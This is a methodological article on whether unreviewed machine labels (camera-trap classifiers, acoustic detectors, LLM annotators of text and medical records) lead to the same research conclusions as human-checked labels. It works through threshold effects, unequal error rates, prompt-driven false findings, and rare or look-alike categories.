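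The researchers used a model that estimates abundance from how often each site has a detection. If each animal has a chance *r* of being recorded in a week, a site with *N* animals has a 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ chance of at least one detection that week. With *r* at 20%, one animal produces a detection in 20% of weeks, and five produce one in 67% of weeks. Sites with more animals therefore have fewer weeks without a detection, which allows the model to infer the likely number.

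The researchers estimated 142 animals from the human-checked labels, then repeated the analysis with unchecked labels at four thresholds. The table counts site-weeks, each covering one camera site for one week. After manual review, 162 of the 194 site-weeks contained an animal and 32 were empty.

| Threshold | Empty site-weeks wrongly filled | Occupied site-weeks missed | Site-weeks classified correctly | Estimated animals |
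|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 15 | 5 | 90% | 241 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 18 | 87% | 181 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 24 | 86% | 148 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 27 | 85% | 117 |

The threshold that classified site-weeks most accurately gave the worst estimate, 70% too high. The threshold of 0.75 missed almost five times as many occupied site-weeks, but its estimate was within 4% of the human-checked one. A team that chose its threshold by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one, and could have discovered the mistake only by comparing the conclusions with and without review.

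The researchers infer that recognising empty weeks correctly mattered more than finding every occupied one. This makes sense where animals are plentiful, because estimates of their numbers then depend heavily on the few empty weeks. If *r* is 20%, a site with detections in five of seven weeks would have about six animals, and one with detections in six weeks would have about nine. At the lowest threshold, the classifier reported false detections in almost half of the truly empty site-weeks.

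But the close match at 0.75 may be partly luck. Raising the threshold increased the misses and reduced the false positives at the same time, so their effects can't be separated using the table, and the errors at 0.75 may have happened to cancel out. The estimates fell steadily from 241 to 117 as the threshold rose, so some threshold was bound to give an estimate near 142. The researchers had a reason to include 0.75, the default setting in a common image-processing program, but raising the threshold to 0.8 lowered the estimate by a fifth. Anyone who wants to use 0.75 elsewhere should first test it on another survey with human-checked labels.

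The human-checked estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 63 to 254 animals, so even the estimate of 241 falls inside it. If the only test had been whether each automated estimate was compatible with the human-checked one, all four thresholds would have passed.

#### The same labels in a different analysis

The King Island data also show that the effect of skipping review depends heavily on how the labels are used. The researchers counted separate visits, treating detections at least an hour apart as independent. The human-checked data contained 2,477 visits, but the unchecked labels at 0.75 contained only 1,012. A manager using visits per camera-day as an index of abundance would have got a figure about 59% too low from the unchecked labels, even though the same labels gave nearly the right answer in the other model.

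Other methods of estimating density also depend on the number of detections. The random encounter model calculates the density of animals, *D*, from the rate at which they pass the camera:

*D* = (*y*/*t*) × *π* / [*v* *r* (2 + *θ*)]

Here *y* is the number of encounters, *t* is the time the cameras were running, and *v* is the animals' speed. The radius of the zone the camera covers is now *r*, and its angle is *θ*. Density is proportional to *y*, so a classifier that misses 20% of fox encounters and makes no false detections will produce a density estimate that is 20% too low. The model has no repeated visits that could be used to estimate how many encounters the classifier missed.

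Another method, distance sampling, uses each animal's distance from the camera to estimate how quickly detections decline with distance, then corrects for the animals missed farther away. If a classifier mostly misses small, distant animals, those misses are part of the estimated decline, so the method can correct for them too. It can't correct for misses close to the camera, because it depends on every animal there being detected.

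Zampetti (2024) tested both methods without human supervision of the labels, first in simulations of different automated classification scenarios and then on roe deer, red foxes and badgers. *Confidence Thresholds* describes the results as promising, particularly for distance sampling. This may be partly because distance sampling accounts for animals missed far from the camera. Both methods need measurements of the camera's field of view, which the King Island survey didn't have, so a team with old images may be unable to use either method, however good its labels are.

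### When the human analysis is the wrong one

A paired comparison measures agreement with the human labels, which can also be wrong. Whytock and colleagues found a nearly black picture that experts had marked as blank. Their classifier labelled it with high certainty as a red duiker, a small antelope, and brightening the picture revealed the duiker. If experts miss many animals in dark images and the classifier finds them, the two analyses may disagree because the one based on human labels is less accurate.

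Mistakes that the experts and the classifier share, like those in the zebra example, don't show up in the comparison. If both mistake bobcats for lynx, the comparison will make human review look unnecessary, even though neither analysis should be used for lynx.

Researchers disagree about how well people can tell Canada lynx from bobcats. Gooliaff and Hodges reported that experts classified images of the two cats inconsistently. Thornton, King and colleagues (2019), in *Reassessing the success of experts and nonexperts*, replied that even non-experts could be highly consistent if they had some training and could see several images of each animal. Thornton and King later worked on the SpeciesNet comparison, which used expert labels as the standard. Their reply supports using those labels, although people with the same training may make the same mistakes.

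A second set of human labels makes the comparison more informative. Lonsinger and colleagues included both a single and a double review, so readers can compare the machine with more than one person. Suppose two experts independently label a season's images and their occupancy estimates for a species differ by 0.04. If the automated estimate differs from each of theirs by 0.05, the case for keeping review for that species is weak, because replacing one expert with another would change the answer almost as much. If the experts differ by 0.01 and the machine differs from each by 0.05, the machine is adding error that people would not.

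For species that people also confuse, the team needs evidence from outside the images. Genetic tests on droppings or hair can show whether lynx live near a camera, and animals with tracking collars, whose species is already known, sometimes walk past one. A few dozen such cases can reveal whether the experts and the machine are making the same mistake, though they are too few to support a full occupancy model.

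## Comparing conclusions with and without review in text and document data

Researchers who study documents often have a large language model (LLM) label them using a prompt that explains the categories. They then use the labels much as ecologists do, for example to test whether one party's manifestos discuss immigration more than another's. Thornton and colleagues found that wildlife analyses with and without human labels agreed in 85–90% of cases. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, ran the same kind of paired comparison on text and got much worse results. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses.

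### Repeating 37 labelling tasks

Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, in which people had already labelled tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and other texts. They gave the texts to 18 models, with five to seven prompts for each task, and collected 13 million labels. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and 3, and Gemma 3. Anyone can download the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

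Each of the 2,361 hypotheses was about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as right-wing economic positions in Conservative and Labour manifestos. The researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on each set of machine labels, and noted whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. They treated the result from the human labels as correct.

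| Source of labels | Reported a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reported a real difference backwards | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Labels from the smallest models did barely better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

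This test is strict because it counts the machine's conclusion as wrong even when the two results are almost the same, such as a *p*-value of 0.06 from the human labels and 0.04 from the machine's. Such cases were common. When the human labels fell just short of significance, the machine labels produced a false difference up to 70% of the time. But error rates were also substantial far from the significance threshold, so borderline results explain only part of the 31%.

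Human labelling on a realistic budget also produces wrong conclusions. When Baumann and colleagues used 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, about 20% of the conclusions were wrong, mainly because a smaller sample can miss real differences. A team that can afford 1,000 labels should therefore compare the machine's 31% with that 20%.

### How labelling errors change a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether politicians in party A post hostile messages more often than those in party B. Let *h* be the true share of a party's posts that are hostile, *m* the share of hostile posts that the classifier misses, and *w* the share of other posts that it wrongly labels hostile. The measured share is then

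*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*w*

If *m* and *w* are the same for both parties, the measured gap between the parties is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *w*). Equal error rates therefore shrink the gap, but unequal rates can create a gap or reverse it. In the table, the classifier misses 10% of each party's hostile posts, and only *w* varies.

| | True share hostile (A, B) | Other posts labelled hostile (A, B) | Measured share hostile (A, B) | True gap | Measured gap |
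|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 40%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 42%, 34% | A higher by 10 points | A higher by 8 points |
| Unequal errors, no real gap | 30%, 30% | 10%, 20% | 34%, 41% | None | B higher by 7 points |
| Unequal errors, real gap | 40%, 30% | 10%, 30% | 42%, 48% | A higher by 10 points | B higher by 6 points |

Shrinkage mostly causes missed findings. With 250 posts from each party, shares like those in the first row would give a *p*-value of about 0.02 with correct labels and about 0.06 with the machine's labels. This probably helps explain why missed differences were the most common error in Baumann and colleagues' test.

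Unequal errors are more dangerous. They could arise here if party B's politicians write more about violent crime and the classifier wrongly labels those posts as hostile. Collecting more posts makes the problem worse, because the margin of error narrows around the wrong answer. With 100,000 posts from each party, the false seven-point gap in the second row would look certain.

A classifier can produce a false difference between groups even when nearly all its labels are right. Suppose 10% of each party's posts are hostile and the classifier finds every one, but it also wrongly flags 1% of party A's other posts and 4% of party B's. About 98% of its labels are correct, but the measured hostile shares are 10.9% for party A and 13.6% for party B. With 2,000 posts from each party, that difference is statistically significant.

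#### Why accuracy and careful prompts offer little protection

Baumann and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong conclusion. Together, the features they considered explained only 15% of the variation, and label accuracy accounted for less than a tenth of that. About two-thirds of the explained variation came from whether there was a significant difference and how close the result was to the significance threshold. In one task on essays, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, the results were worse than random errors would have produced at the same F1 score, which suggests the errors were unequal between groups.

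Accuracy still matters, because when the F1 score fell below 0.5, the risk of a wrong conclusion was usually above 40%. But a good score on a standard test isn't enough reason to choose a model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar scores can disagree in ways that change scientific conclusions.

Adding detail or examples to the prompt made almost no difference on average, but changing the model or the wording often changed the answer to a particular question. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the most interesting result can therefore present a false finding for almost any hypothesis, and readers would have no way to tell. Human labelling makes this harder because hiring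 new annotators for every attempt is slow and expensive.

### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 37 tasks with 2026 models. The closest substitute is a smaller test in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). It covered 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026, two tasks with no effect to find, and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some deliberately slanted.

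In the first task, the models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so any "AI" label was presumably false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11–13% of them as AI when given them in batches of ten, but none when given them one at a time. The five newest models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, labelled no more than about 2% as AI in any usable run.

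In the second task, the models compared two days of a person's food diary and judged which was lower in calories. The later day was lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted a run as a false finding if the model chose the later day at least 53% of the time, and GPT 5.5 did so in five of its seven usable runs. However, with 100 pairs, chance alone would produce a result of at least 53% almost a third of the time. A result needs to reach about 59% to be statistically significant, and only two runs did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

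These results are encouraging, but neither task compared two groups of texts, so unequal error rates between groups couldn't show up. Thomas and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on better models. Researchers would publicly register their prompt, settings and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nearly three-quarters of the false findings disappeared when the next model repeated the task, and the average wait for a new model would have been about two weeks. Registration stops a researcher from choosing a prompt to suit the result, but it doesn't correct mistakes that successive models share.

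### Machines on systematic reviews

Some of the strongest evidence for automation comes from systematic reviews, which collect and combine the studies on a medical question. Reviewers screen thousands of papers to decide which qualify, then extract the data from those that do. Automation has only a modest human standard to beat here, since *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, though most are minor.

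*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, tested a workflow called otto-SR against graduate-level researchers. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction.

| Measure | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible papers accepted (recall) | 32,357 citations from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
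| Ineligible papers rejected | Same citations | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international network known for rigorous systematic reviews. The workflow found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had found 64. In at least half of the reviews, it wrongly excluded no eligible studies. The new analyses produced a statistically significant result in two reviews that had lacked one, and in another review a previously significant result was no longer significant.

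But two people verified otto-SR's output before the team combined the results, so those changed conclusions don't show that people can be left out. The check was probably essential. If otto-SR wrongly accepted 2.1% of ineligible papers, as it did in the screening test, it would have let through about 3,000 of the 146,276 citations, far more than the 114 eligible studies. The Cochrane exercise supports using a machine with human review instead of people working alone. Claims that LLMs could conduct reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance" appeared in the 2025 abstract but are not in the revised version.

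The developers ran this evaluation themselves. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* identifies their leader as Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and describes the tool as still unreleased in 2026, which makes it hard for others to repeat the test.

Results from other LLM screening tools have been less consistent. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1* (2026) lists studies in which recall ranged from 42% to 96%. In one, the worst set-up accepted 10,279 ineligible papers out of 22,665 citations. Performance varied more between reviews than between models, so the paper recommends using an LLM as a second screener, with a person settling disagreements. Cochrane's CESAR project, which Tahmasebi and colleagues helped design, should provide better evidence. It will test several tools against a shared control group and add or drop tools as results come in.

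### Machines on patient records

Medical researchers also need information that doctors have written in free text, such as when a cancer got worse. Trained staff have usually read the records and entered these facts in a database. Flatiron Health, a US company that assembles cancer records for research, announced in July 2025 that extraction by LLMs and by humans gave almost the same estimates of how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, across 14 cancer types.

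Flatiron ran the comparison on its own data and has a commercial interest in the answer. The design is still good, because a second expert read the same records and the company scored both the LLM and the first expert against that reading. To judge such datasets, Flatiron also repeats a real analysis in addition to measuring the accuracy of each variable. In *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, two people each read the records of 349 to 500 patients to create the test sets.

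*Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* also reports almost identical survival curves from extracted and original data. But it used 160 synthetic patient letters, which are probably tidier than real hospital notes.

LLM processing and manual review can agree on one variable but not on another. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, LLM processing of breast cancer records took 12 days and two physicians, while manual review took seven months and five physicians. The two methods gave nearly the same rate of breast-conserving surgery (63.5% and 63.9%). But the LLM recorded 41 survival events and the manual reviewers only 11, so survival analyses based on the two could easily disagree. The paper suggests that tired reviewers overlooked deaths mentioned in scattered parts of the records. If so, the analysis based on manual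 review is less reliable, but confirming this would require checking the 41 events. The LLM was worse at cancer staging, which was missing for 12.2% of patients compared with 3.1% under manual review.

An overall survival curve can also match even when a comparison between groups of patients is wrong. If one hospital writes shorter notes, for example, an LLM might miss more of its patients' test results and make their care look worse. Mbah, Ho and colleagues, all at Flatiron, checked for this problem in *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* by using both kinds of data to examine inequities in testing and survival among women with metastatic breast cancer. A project that plans to compare groups should test that comparison directly, as they did.

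### Why text looks worse than wildlife

The 31% and 85–90% figures measure different things, which explains part of the contrast between them. An ecologist may accept a change in occupancy from 0.52 to 0.47 as a close match, while Baumann and colleagues counted any result that crossed the significance threshold as an error. They also averaged over many models and prompts, including weak ones, whereas the wildlife comparison tested one classifier and used automatic rules to correct its labels.

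The data also differ. Repeated recording periods let an occupancy model account for missed animals, but a tweet normally appears only once in a dataset. If the classifier mislabels it, the regression has no second observation to reveal the mistake.

Effects in text and document data are often smaller as well. Researchers should still be able to detect a forest animal's absence from bare mountain tops despite many labelling errors, but two newspapers may differ in tone by only a few percentage points. Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of a wrong conclusion fell as the real difference grew.

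Many text categories are also contested. No test can settle whether a news story frames immigration as a threat, as a genetic test sometimes can when a photographed cat might be a lynx or a bobcat. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour, but over 65% with some models for tasks on ideology, factual accuracy and framing. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, raise the related concern that a model may apply its own definition of a category instead of the one in the prompt.

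Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well human annotators agreed on a task and how often the machine's conclusions were wrong. This is at most weak evidence against this explanation, because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Most tasks with a known agreement score therefore had a perfect one, which left little variation to study. Removing the disputed texts may also have made the labelling easier than in a real project.

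The most important difference is probably that errors in text tend to be related to the variable under study. An animal looks much the same at any elevation, although thick forest can hide it. But a politician's party affects the words in a speech, and the classifier uses those words to label it. About half of Baumann and colleagues' hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword, such as "Trump". The keyword was part of the model's input, so any association the model had with it could affect the label.

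### Conditions for using unreviewed labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out what economists need in order to use LLM labels in an estimate. Their work had funding from an applied AI centre at the University of Chicago and from MIT's Altman Family Fund. They treat the model as a black box, so their conditions don't depend on which model a researcher uses:

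1. The researcher must define the concept and have a way of measuring it that they would trust if time and money were unlimited. Usually this means that the researcher or another expert reads each text carefully.
2. They must apply that method to a small validation sample from their own data.
3. They must use the sample to correct the final estimate for the model's errors.

The third condition goes beyond common practice. Many researchers check a few hundred labels, report that 90% were right, and then analyse the machine's labels as if all of them were. As the example of the two parties shows, labels that are 90% accurate can lead to a correct result, a missed one or a false one. Ludwig and colleagues found that, without a validation sample, changing the model or the prompt's wording could change the size, significance and even the direction of estimates in finance and political economy.

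The first condition can be hard to meet for contested categories, because experts may not agree on any method. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2025) proposes a way to test LLM measurements when no reliable benchmark exists. But hiring reviewers won't solve the problem if a team can't say what a correct label would be.

Researchers disagree about how much the machine's labels add once a validation sample exists. Ludwig and colleagues report that a corrected estimate is often more precise than one from the validation sample alone. In Baumann and colleagues' test, 1,000 human labels on their own gave fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that also used machine labels. The benefit probably depends on the model's accuracy and the size of the dataset, so a team should compare the margins of error with and without the machine's labels on its own data.

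For forecasting from text, Ludwig and colleagues instead require that the model not have seen the test data during training. An LLM that "predicts" share prices from old headlines may be reproducing outcomes from its training data, and checking its labels by hand wouldn't reveal that.

A validation sample can also show whether error rates differ between groups, if it includes enough records from each. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of party A's non-hostile posts and 20% of party B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need to check about 200 non-hostile posts from each party. For rates of 1% and 4%, it would need more than 400 from each. The team should therefore sample each party separately.

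## Rare and easily confused categories

In the wildlife comparisons, the analyses with and without review agreed least for rare species and look-alikes. This is partly because, when one category is far more common than another, a small share of its records can outnumber all the records of the rarer one.

Suppose a survey has 10,000 images of bobcats and 50 of lynx, and the classifier mislabels 1% of the bobcats as lynx and finds 90% of the lynx. Of the 145 images it labels as lynx, 45 show lynx and 100 show bobcats, a precision of 31%. Its accuracy over all the images is still 99%. A classifier that labelled every cat as a bobcat would find no lynx but have a slightly higher accuracy of 99.5%.

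In general, let *h* be the prevalence of a category, *R* the classifier's recall for it, and *w* the share of all other records that wrongly get its label. Then

precision = *hR* / [*hR* + (1 − *h*)*w*]

The table applies the formula to the same classifier, with *R* at 90% and *w* at 1%, at five levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 31% |
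| 0.1% | 8% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of lynx and bobcats would report a precision of 99%, but precision in the survey would be only 31%. Finding all 50 lynx would raise it only to 33%. For nine in ten lynx labels to be right, the classifier could mislabel only five of the 10,000 bobcats as lynx. By the rule of three, the team would need to test it on about 6,000 bobcat images without a mistake to show that the error rate was that low.

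At the pace of Ontario's staff, a reviewer could check the 145 images labelled as lynx in about ten minutes and correct the 100 that show bobcats. But the five missed lynx are among the 9,905 images labelled as bobcats, which would take 11 hours to check. Reviewing only the lynx labels can therefore raise precision to 100%, but recall stays at 90%.

### A monkey's call in 35,805 hours of sound

*Automated acoustic detection of Geoffroy's spider monkey highlights tipping points* (Lawson, Rizos and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a rare sound in a very large set of recordings. To learn where this endangered monkey lives, the researchers placed recorders for a week at each of 341 sites in and around Costa Rica's Osa Peninsula. They used a classifier to search the recordings for the "whinny", the monkey's most common call.

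The classifier returned 2,977 true detections and 52,248 false ones, so only about one in 19 was real. The team listened to every detection. Running the classifier and checking its output took eight weeks, whereas one person working eight-hour days would need more than 12 years to play all the recordings once.

The true calls came from 64 sites, but all the sites had false detections, so the unchecked data would have shown monkeys at every site. After checking removed the false detections, Lawson and colleagues found no monkeys where forest cover was below 80% or within a kilometre of a paved road.

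Human review would still have been necessary with a much better classifier. False detections averaged 153 per site. With a hundredth as many, the average would be 1.5, and if they were distributed randomly, nearly four in five sites would still have at least one.

The classifier's reported test precision of 53% is the average of two precisions, one for whinnies and one for everything else. If nearly all the "no whinny" labels were right, precision for whinnies was only about 6%, close to what the team got in the field. Someone planning this work could easily have taken 53% as the precision for whinnies and expected to check about 5,600 clips instead of 55,000. The reported recall of 75% is the same kind of average, so recall for whinnies alone could have been as low as 50%.

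Missed calls probably did little harm at most sites, because sites with monkeys generally produced dozens of calls over a few days. The listeners also seem to have accepted few false detections, since no site had only one confirmed call. If they had wrongly accepted one false detection in a thousand, there would be about 52 false records, and some would probably have been the only record at their site.

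The absences outside forest are less certain. The team trained the classifier on calls from forest sites, because their pilot study had found no monkeys anywhere else. If the classifier works less well in plantations, or if monkeys there call differently, it would miss calls that reviewers couldn't find by listening only to its detections.

### Four causes that need different remedies

A classifier can do badly on a category because the category has too few training examples, looks like another, or isn't on the classifier's list. Some records show things nobody expected, so no category exists for them.

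#### Too few training examples

Training optimizes a model's accuracy across all images, so errors on a species with few images have little effect on its overall score. When Hockerts and colleagues trained classifiers with the uneven numbers of images per species that a real survey produces, accuracy rose for common species and fell for rare ones.

Models seem to need fewer training examples than they used to. *Standing on Open Shoulders* describes how a researcher retrained DeepFaune, a classifier of European animals, to recognise 28 UK categories. Training on an average of about 150 images per category gave a macro-F1 of 0.838 on other people's photographs, compared with 0.839 for ten times as many images. In an older study it cites, species with fewer than 500 training images had an average recall of 75%, with wide variation.

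But only 12 species in the UK test had more than three images, so the result is weak evidence about the rarest animals. The paper suggests collecting images from new sites and of easily confused species, rather than more images like those already collected. For a rare species, even a modest collection can take many hours to gather. Lawson and colleagues listened to 600 hours of recordings to get 591 training calls, about one an hour.

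#### Look-alikes

More examples help only if the records show the difference between the two categories, and many photographs don't. Gooliaff and Hodges (2018), in *Measuring agreement among experts in classifying camera images of similar species*, asked 27 wildlife professionals to label good-quality photographs as bobcat, lynx or unknown. They all chose the same species for only 24% of 259 images. For 39%, at least one expert said bobcat and another said lynx. When the experts saw 40 of the images again ten weeks later, they changed seven answers on average. Agreement was much lower for summer photographs, probably because lynx lose their thick grey winter coats and look more like bobcats.

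The experts saw single images without location information, which made the task harder than ordinary review. But *Error rates in wildlife image classification* (Gooliaff and Hodges, 2019) reports that even the 56 trained students in Thornton and colleagues' 2019 reply, who saw several pictures of each animal, got 3.4% of the photo sets wrong.

That is a good score, but the precision formula also applies to people. A person who mislabelled 3.4% of the 10,000 bobcats as lynx would report 340 false lynx, compared with the classifier's 100. People who know that lynx are scarce may be more cautious. Even so, one person labelling everything from scratch could produce a worse lynx dataset than the same person checking the classifier's 145 lynx labels.

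A new version of a model can improve overall but get worse at identifying a rare category that resembles a common one. The UK project built two versions of its classifier, the second from a newer base model, and tested both on 20,212 images. Overall accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6%, and the number of roe deer labelled as fallow deer fell from 407 to 126. But the number of images labelled as muntjac, a small introduced deer, rose from 91 to 242. Every muntjac label was wrong in both versions, and both missed the three images that did show muntjac. Teams therefore need to retest rare categories whenever they change the model.

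Confusing two categories can also do more harm in one direction than the other. Britain's native red squirrel has legal protection, while the introduced grey squirrel competes with it and carries a virus that usually kills reds. Researchers are developing feeders to give greys contraceptive bait, and *Standing on Open Shoulders* considers using a classifier to decide when such a feeder, or a trap, should operate. Mistaking a red squirrel for a grey could harm a protected animal, whereas the opposite error would only miss one grey.

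On images from its training sites, the classifier separated red and grey squirrels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.99 for each. On images from outside those sites, its first version labelled 14 of 2,742 grey squirrel images as red, which is the less serious mistake. It also labelled all three red squirrel images as grey. Those three came from one sequence, so they count as a single failure and can't provide an error rate, but they show that the 0.99 can't be relied on at a new site.

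The decision rule for such a device should reflect how much worse it is to harm a red squirrel than to miss a grey. If it is 100 times as bad, the device should operate only when the chance that the animal is red is below about 1%. Setting that threshold requires plenty of local images of red squirrels. A weighing platform provides separate evidence, since its designers expect a minimum weight of 450 grams to exclude all reds and admit over 90% of greys. If the feeder opened only when the camera and the scale both indicated a grey, a red squirrel that the camera misidentified would probably still be too light to open it.

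#### Categories missing from the model's list

When a classifier has no category for a species, it gives the animal some other label, so the record of that animal is lost and a false record of another species may take its place. DeepFaune, for example, has no muntjac category, so a reviewer looking for muntjac would have to search the images it gave other labels or left undefined.

SpeciesNet can miss a species even when that species is on its list. It missed two species in Tabak's surveys, Canada lynx and nyala. Lynx was presumably on the list, because the same classifier gave good lynx results in the Washington comparison. Both animals have look-alikes, which may partly explain the misses. Gooliaff and Hodges mention nyala and greater kudu as another pair that people find hard to tell apart.

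Reviewing every image labelled as the missed species would have achieved little in those surveys. But when Tabak simulated a review of 15–27% of the images, chosen to suit the occupancy model, the occupancy estimates were within an average of 0.04 of those from a full review, including for lynx.

The classifier's vaguer labels are a good place to look for missing species. SpeciesNet can return a family or a broader group when its confidence is low, and in the UK test it labelled 2,264 images only as members of the deer family, where a reviewer could look for an unlisted deer.

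#### Things nobody expected

In the Galaxy Zoo project, more than 100,000 volunteers sorted almost 900,000 objects from a sky survey, mostly by answering simple questions about the shapes of galaxies. One volunteer, a Dutch schoolteacher named Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange object beside a spiral galaxy. It became known as Hanny's Voorwerp (Dutch for "object"). Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2009) argued in *Galaxy Zoo* that it was a gas cloud still lit by a quasar (an extremely bright galactic centre) that had since faded.

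The project had no category for the object van Arkel asked about, so a classifier trained on the volunteers' answers could not have reported it. The project team's review, *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), notes that van Arkel was not the first volunteer to see the object, but the first to ask about it. She could ask because the project had a forum. Volunteers there also collected more than 250 small, round, green galaxies, which they called "Peas" and which turned out to be forming stars at an extremely high rate.

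A project that wants reviewers to find surprises should give them a place to report what they find and have an expert read the reports. Reviewers also need to see the whole record. The Voorwerp was next to the galaxy that volunteers were classifying, so a pipeline that crops each picture to its main subject could have cut it out.

Lintott and colleagues point out that the object was clearly unusual in the survey's own measurements, because it was bright in one colour band and faint or undetectable in the other four. Software could have listed objects with odd colours for an astronomer to examine, so the discovery doesn't prove that people must look at everything.

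O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, used software to score 99.6 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope by how anomalous they looked, which took two and a half days. They then inspected the 5,000 images with the highest scores, which came down to 1,339 after they removed duplicates. Of these, 163 were ordinary galaxies and 43 fitted no known class.

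The software learned from labelled examples of odd objects, which the researchers increased from three to 375. It gave high scores to at least one kind of object, the lensed quasar, before the training examples included any. But O'Ryan and Gómez inspected only about one image in 20,000, so the number of anomalies they missed is unknown. These may include large objects that filled the frame, which tended to get low scores. A search like this greatly reduces the work of finding surprises, but a team should also check a random sample of low-scoring records.

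### What the remedies can repair

The lynx example shows how much checking different remedies need. The table assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes.

| What people check | Images checked | False lynx left | Lynx still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Every lynx label | 145 | 0 | 5 |
| Every lynx label and 1,000 random bobcat labels | 1,145 | 0 | Probably 4 or 5 |
| Everything | 10,050 | 0 | 0 |

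Reviewing every rare positive is usually worthwhile, because the labels are few and many of them are wrong. For look-alikes, reviewers should see all the frames from a visit and be able to answer "unknown". Gooliaff and Hodges recommend consulting at least five experts. In their test, one expert's answer matched the majority answer of all 27 for 87% of images, and the majority answer of five experts matched it for more than 90%. When a project must be certain that a species is present, they advise getting physical or genetic evidence.

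#### Merging look-alikes

If the team replaces "lynx" and "bobcat" with a single category, the confusion between them disappears. In the UK test, DeepFaune's accuracy was 56.5% when only the exact species counted as correct and 91.4% when broader groups such as "squirrel" also counted. Merging categories is a good solution if the study doesn't need the exact species, as may be the case when measuring how often medium-sized cats use a trail.

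Merging similar categories is a poor solution for monitoring the rare one. If every lynx in the example vanished, the combined count would fall only from 10,050 to 10,000. Merging can also hide a failure. Under the broader scoring, three of the four models in the UK test got a perfect F1 for red squirrels, although none had labelled a single one as red. Managers may also need the distinction for legal reasons. In England and Wales, closed seasons restrict the culling of roe and fallow deer but not muntjac, so a count of "deer" can't support a lawful cull plan.

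#### Ruling labels out by location

DeepFaune reported a raccoon and a chamois, a mountain goat-antelope, in two difficult British images. Range maps like those in the SpeciesNet comparison would have excluded these two species, but they wouldn't have helped with the roe deer labelled as fallow, because roe and fallow deer both live in Britain.

The risk of misidentification is greatest at the edge of a species' range. In 2016, someone photographed a cat near Prince George in British Columbia, farther north than anyone had confirmed a bobcat. Local biologists split evenly between bobcat and lynx, then leaned towards bobcat or a possible hybrid after seeing pictures of its paws. Gooliaff and Hodges later showed their experts another photograph of the same animal without giving the location, and 26 of the 27 called it a bobcat, while the other answered "unknown".

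A filter based on the known range would have discarded that record as an error. Gooliaff and Hodges add that if they had relied on images alone, mislabelling even a few of the northernmost bobcats would have moved the edge of their map a couple of hundred kilometres south. A map based on filtered labels can't show a species spreading beyond the range the filter allows. It is therefore safer to use location to send unlikely labels to a reviewer, and to automatically delete only the practically impossible ones.

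#### Sampling the common and empty labels

A random sample is an inefficient way to search for very rare animals that the classifier missed. If the team checked 300 of the 9,905 images labelled as bobcats, it would have an 86% chance of finding none of the five lynx. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would have to check about 4,500 images, nearly half.

A small sample can't establish that recall is good, either. If 300 sampled bobcat labels include no lynx, the upper limit on the error rate is still 1%, which would allow for 99 missed lynx among all the bobcat labels. With 45 lynx found, recall could be as low as 31%. The sample is more useful for detecting a large failure, such as a locally common species missing from the classifier's list.

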